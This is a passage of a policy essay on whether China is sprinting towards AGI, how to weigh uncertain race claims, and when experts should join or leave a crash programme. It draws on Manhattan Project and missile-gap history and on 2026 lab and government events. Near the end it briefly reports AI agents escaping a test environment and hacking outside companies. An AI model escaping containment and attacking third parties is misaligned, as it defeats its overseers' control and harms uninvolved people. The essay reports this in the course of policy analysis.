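Some of that evidence is now out of date. China's 2017 AI plan used a term that can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI, and readers could safely assume it meant general-purpose AI. That reading is now hard to defend because the new Five-Year Plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. More Chinese scientists also now see AI that improves itself as a promising route to AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Another article in The Wire China says it is a misconception that Beijing's interest in deployment means China does not take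 AGI seriously.

China could also change course quickly. Hsu thought its scientists could do world-class follow-up work once they had a clear target and government orders. Yang Jianlei made points that support both sides in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (June 2026), an article in the Party theory journal 红旗文稿. Yang called AI a tool of production and said that competition was moving from the size of models to their practical use. But he also praised China's system for concentrating national resources on key fields, and named advanced training chips as a bottleneck.

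An older study, CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, describes work at some 30 Chinese organisations, including studies of the brain and of brain-computer interfaces, which China regarded as steps towards general AI. American defence officials also point to China's armed forces, and the Pentagon's annual reports on China have for years described a drive for "intelligentized" warfare. That is good evidence that China's military is adopting AI, but China could do this without trying to build AGI.

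The case that China is racing lacks evidence that ambition has led to a crash programme. The heads of Chinese labs want AGI, as do their American counterparts, but the claim as written is about the government. A line in a Five-Year Plan shows official interest, but not funding or a deadline. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AI self-improvement differently from Silicon Valley, and that few expect software alone to set off a rapid intelligence explosion.

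In mid-November 2026 the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, discussed an intelligence explosion. By jacquesthibs's account, the article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article partly weakens the adoption case, because people who take an intelligence explosion seriously have a reason to want to control it first. It also suggests that some in the Party see the danger of racing carelessly. But it did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. A July commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), also treated loss of control as a real risk, but it rejected any halt to development and blamed American inattention to safety.

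An observer can learn less from the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", less than two months after he had ruled out cooperating with China on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Either country could keep such a promise while sprinting towards AGI. Udinmwen (2026) also points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

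### Who makes the claim, and who can check it

Lovely looked for the evidence behind Helberg's statement. In the commission's 793-page report, he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He asked why the commission had left out its evidence if it had any, but he did not conclude that China wasn't racing. Reuters had printed Helberg's words unchallenged in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report. By 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* was citing the commission's recommendation as one of the "growing calls" for government involvement. Repeating a claim adds no evidence if everyone who repeats it relies on the same unsupported statement.

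A motive for claiming that a rival is racing is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Companies can gain from the claim. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe American AI firms using it to ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Others gain from denying it, such as chip sellers who want to export to China and Chinese officials who want fewer controls. Not everyone who acts on the rivalry is after money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites reporting by WIRED that traced the 2022 chip controls to several people who had worked at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Belfield had praised CSET for using data on chips and talent to deflate race rhetoric.

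Someone who claims that a rival is racing may say that the evidence is secret. Belfield warned that secrecy can shut out doubters. Rotblat was one such doubter, and the authorities threatened to deport him to stop him from telling colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. Experts may also keep quiet because they fear losing their security clearances and harming their careers. Belfield also worried that people feel flattered when they are given secrets. Ellsberg wrote that his clearances had been his "undoing", because privileged access to the estimates made him and his colleagues surer of a threat that did not exist. Ruhl, commenting under Belfield's post, thought the "secrecy heuristic", the habit of trusting information more because it is secret, might be a big problem.

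But governments have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting informants and keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading. Secret intelligence also finally disproved the missile gap in 1961. Someone without a clearance can still ask what kind of evidence exists, how confident the analysts are, whether any agency dissents, and whether anyone with an interest in disproving the claim has seen the material. If officials won't answer even those questions, the claim deserves less weight, but still some.

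### The verdict, and when to look again

On the public evidence, the Chinese government has probably not begun a crash programme for AGI. China is behind and short of chips, and its government is making the shortage worse for the sake of self-sufficiency. The check cannot rule out a hidden programme or show that China will stay on this course. An American crash programme would be one of the likelier reasons for China to change course. Gwern imagined Xi declaring a national emergency after seeing the United States reach AGI. If China began a sprint in response to a real American one, it would not be mistaken in believing that its rival was racing.

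Someone who accepts this verdict should write down now what would overturn it. Good candidates are:

- Beijing lifts its limits on Nvidia chips and pools several companies' computing power in one project.
- An official document gives AGI a deadline, or a budget in the tens of billions of dollars a year.
- Several leading researchers stop publishing within a few months of each other, or the main labs stop releasing models at the same time.

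A sudden narrowing of the American lead would matter, but by itself it would change only the estimate of how close China is, since better distillation could produce it. People who believe China is sprinting should also list what would change their minds. They might agree to drop the claim if, a year from now, the chip limits are still in force and the Five-Year Plan's mention of AGI has led to nothing larger than ordinary research grants.

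The next check should come soon, and the beginning of March 2027 would be a sensible date. With a gap of six to nine months, China could catch up completely between yearly reviews. Estimates can also change as fast as the American ones did in 1961.

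## Deciding whether to support, join or leave a crash programme

Suppose a policy worker checks the evidence carefully and still sees a 30% chance that a rival is sprinting. Belfield's rule is to support a sprint only when highly confident that a rival is sprinting, so under that rule the worker would not support one. But the rule doesn't account for how bad it would be to lose.

### Doubt when the stakes are high

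Ruhl objected that Belfield was relying on hindsight. Ruhl wrote that when a government knows little about its enemy, scepticism is not obviously the right response, and the government should weigh the possible outcomes instead. In 1942 those included a Nazi state that permanently dominated its region or even became a global superpower.

Belfield largely conceded this, but thought better information would still have helped. Both men can be right, because a physicist in 1941 could have had good reason both to start work on a bomb and to want better intelligence from Germany.

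Ruhl's defence works better for the physicists than for the missile analysts. In 1941 Germany had not yet made its decision. By 1960 the American agencies had admitted how little evidence they had and disagreed widely about what it meant, so anyone who still felt certain had less excuse.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. They are illustrative only. Suppose that sprinting always adds 2 points of harm, because it brings a dangerous technology forward and leaves less time to make it safe. If the rival is sprinting, a sprint in response averts 10 points of harm. If *p* is the probability that the rival is sprinting, a sprint is worth 10*p* − 2, so it pays when *p* is above 20%. At 30% the options look like this:

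| Choice | Rival sprinting (30%) | Rival not sprinting (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not sprint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sprint now | +8 | −2 | +1.0 |
| Learn the truth, then decide | +8 | 0 | +2.4 |
| Sprint now, and perhaps provoke an idle rival | +8 | −4 | −0.4 |

Sprinting now beats doing nothing, as Ruhl would expect, but learning the truth first beats sprinting now by 1.4 points. That difference is the value of information, which is how much learning a fact before deciding is expected to improve the outcome. A government should therefore accept a delay that lowers its expected outcome by up to 1.4 points to find out. Real intelligence is worth less because it can be wrong. A source who gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, would be worth about 0.6 points.

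Ruhl could say that 10 points is far too low for a Nazi bomb. If the figure is 100, the threshold for sprinting falls to 2%, and waiting also becomes harder to justify. Knowing the truth is still worth only 1.4 points, since it can only prevent the harm of a needless sprint. But if the delay lets a sprinting rival do a tenth of the damage, waiting adds 3 points of harm instead of 0.3. A government should then start sprinting and keep checking while it works.

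For AI, the harm of sprinting may grow along with the harm of losing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that people who want to race to superintelligence assume it could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces. If so, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. If both harms are ten times larger, the threshold returns to 20%. Someone who uses the danger of losing to argue for a sprint therefore has to treat the danger of an accident as equally serious.

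The last row of the table includes the possibility that a sprint provokes an idle rival into sprinting. If the chance of that is 50% and it lowers the payoff by 4 points, the sprint's expected value falls from +1.0 to −0.4, and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. Nobody knows the true chance, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

This assumes that sprinting against an idle rival is a mistake. Some supporters of a race disagree because they see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, so whether the rival is sprinting doesn't affect the decision. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. They expect that inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would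 look very different from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, since a data centre can easily switch between the two.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Information can also do harm, although the example treats it as always helpful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

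If two teams each think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a chance of disaster that depends on what the teams know. When neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take full precautions and the chance is zero. When each knows only its own capability, the chance is 33%. When both know both capabilities, it rises to 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worth competing. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but when the teams care less about losing and capability matters little, it can be safer for both to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

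This result is not a reason to skip the check, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is racing. They study what happens when teams learn how close they are, while Belfield wanted to know whether the rival was racing at all. But a government that investigates a rival's intentions will usually also learn how close the rival is, and may then publish what it finds.

Later modelling suggests that openness is dangerous in fewer cases. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information in risky technology races*, thought two of the earlier assumptions unrealistic: that the more capable team is certain to win, and that only the winner's carelessness matters. They added luck and let the loser cause accidents too. According to the published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but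 may drastically cut safety if they learn that they are close. Openness is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. They also advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

The advice therefore depends on how much a few months' lead is worth. An official who expects self-improving AI to turn such a lead into a decisive one should hesitate to announce that the rival is close. If armed forces need years to adopt AI, openness is the safer choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) gives another reason to be careful about telling people they are losing. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and their unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, not on the level of risk or their attitude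 to it. Managers of an AI company may behave differently from people playing a simplified game, but they would also be under far more pressure.

### Arguing for a sprint

Belfield's third lesson was that scientists should not give up their power easily. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said he did not understand the lesson. He thought the physicists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. He asked what it would look like for scientists not to give up their power.

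Belfield answered that before a sprint begins, scientists should not tell themselves that it is inevitable and that they may as well support it loudly in the hope of shaping it, because politicians and generals cannot launch one without them. He added that after it begins, scientists do not have to stay if there turns out to be no race and they have no influence over the programme. His example was the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer, Fermi and other leading physicists strongly opposed in 1949. They lost the argument and continued to take part. Ellsberg believed that only his own father, who designed factories, had left over it.

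This answers Shah's question but only part of his objection. In 1941 the physicists could tell officials something new, that a bomb would work. By July 1945 the government had the factories and nearly had the weapon. Seventy scientists then signed Szilárd's petition, which asked Truman to decide himself whether to use the bomb, and only after Japan had refused to surrender. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the secretary of state, James Byrnes, kept the petition from reaching the president. The physicists had much more power to start the programme than to direct it afterwards, so a scientist who wants to set conditions should do so before joining.

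Amodei makes the best-known current case for joining to shape the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a careful company can lead others to adopt its safety practices, and that this works better if the company is ahead. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. As evidence of influence, he says that rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. This is a believable account of how practices spread, but it doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the acceleration, which Amodei has an obvious interest in believing.

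### Rotblat's exit, and those who stayed

Joseph Rotblat began to doubt the German threat long before he left Los Alamos. When he arrived early in 1944, he saw how much effort the bomb was taking even with America's resources, and realised that Germany was unlikely to manage it. He stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, as he explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. In March, he was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. But he asked to leave only towards the end of the year, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its project.

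Ellsberg wrote that the authorities silenced Rotblat by threatening to deport him. Rotblat mentions no such threat in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 writing. He describes a thick security file containing accusations that he was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He was vulnerable because he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, for reasons unconnected with the project. But the file contained invented conversations with dates that he could easily disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

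A third version appeared in The New York Review of Books after Rotblat's death in 2005. Its writer had exchanged e-mails with Rotblat and reported a threat of arrest. The 1985 account is the earliest and fullest of the three, so the deportation story needs caution. In all three, Rotblat could not give his colleagues his reasons, which is the part that matters most to Belfield.

Rotblat learned from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, what American investigators had found out in Strasbourg about the German project. His colleagues at Los Alamos may not have known this, though one commenter under Belfield's post said that Rotblat had acted on information available to everyone there. Everyone could see how slowly the work was going and how badly the war was going for Germany.

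Rotblat later collected the reasons others gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

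The argument about Japan was serious, and would have been a reason to stay even for someone who knew there was no German bomb. But it was not the reason many of them had joined. People who join a sprint can guard against this by writing down beforehand why they are joining and what discovery would make them leave, and by asking whether they would be free to explain their departure. They may still find leaving hard. Rotblat himself wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

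### The atmosphere at RAND

Ellsberg's memories of RAND in the late 1950s help explain why so few people reconsider. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, and the building's lights stayed on all night for colleagues who kept their own hours. At lunch they talked only about work. He and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, declined a generous retirement plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect it. When his former Harvard adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg replied that he would gladly do the job without pay. He felt he knew more about the danger than generals or presidents did, and he called this feeling "an enlivening burden".

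Belfield found this strikingly similar to life among people who work on AI risk. He had heard them make the same remarks about pensions and working for free. The likeness is uncomfortable but proves very little, because people facing a real emergency would also work late and neglect their pensions. Belfield notes that the Manhattan Project felt much the same. Turning down a pension shows that someone sincerely believes in the danger, but it doesn't help us judge whether the danger exists.

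RAND's habits of argument are a more useful warning. At Ellsberg's first meeting there, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg was delighted to find people who argued so openly. Yet this frankness did not reveal that the missile gap didn't exist, because the analysts were arguing about how to survive a Soviet attack and relied on the same secret estimates of Soviet strength. Even at dinner parties, the men with clearances shared secrets in corners while their wives, who had none, kept away. The Army and Navy officials who came closest to the truth worked outside RAND. A member of a group like this should therefore find out whether anyone in it disputes the threat itself, and whether the group regularly talks to an outsider who does.

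### How much power experts had in 2026

Belfield wrote in 2022 that researchers' opposition had meaningfully slowed America's progress towards autonomous weapons, which he gave as evidence that experts still have power. A company can also refuse to help, but the government can punish it and a competitor may do the work instead. In 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging them to resist the pressure. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's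 decision in September by two votes to one, although a court in California had ruled a parallel designation unconstitutional.

Employees also tried acting together across companies. On 28 July, more than 1,200 people at the leading labs, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Their request for government help was much weaker than the threat to leave that Belfield recommended.

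The heads of the labs soon went further. A week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every lab, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with China. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

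The experts got a voluntary accord, signed by President Trump and six AI companies on 29 September, that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By late October, lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Experts had put a slowdown on the political agenda but had not shown that they could get one into law.

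David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, and Bolt (2026) reports his challenge approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Anthropic has since shown that he was partly right. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Slowing the whole field would require an agreement between competitors, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

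Amodei has done more than most to argue for slowing down, yet he opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Belfield's imagined advocate of a sprint has the same fear. But Amodei wants to use America's lead to buy time for safety work. That plan works only if the lead is real, so he needs accurate information about China as much as Belfield does.
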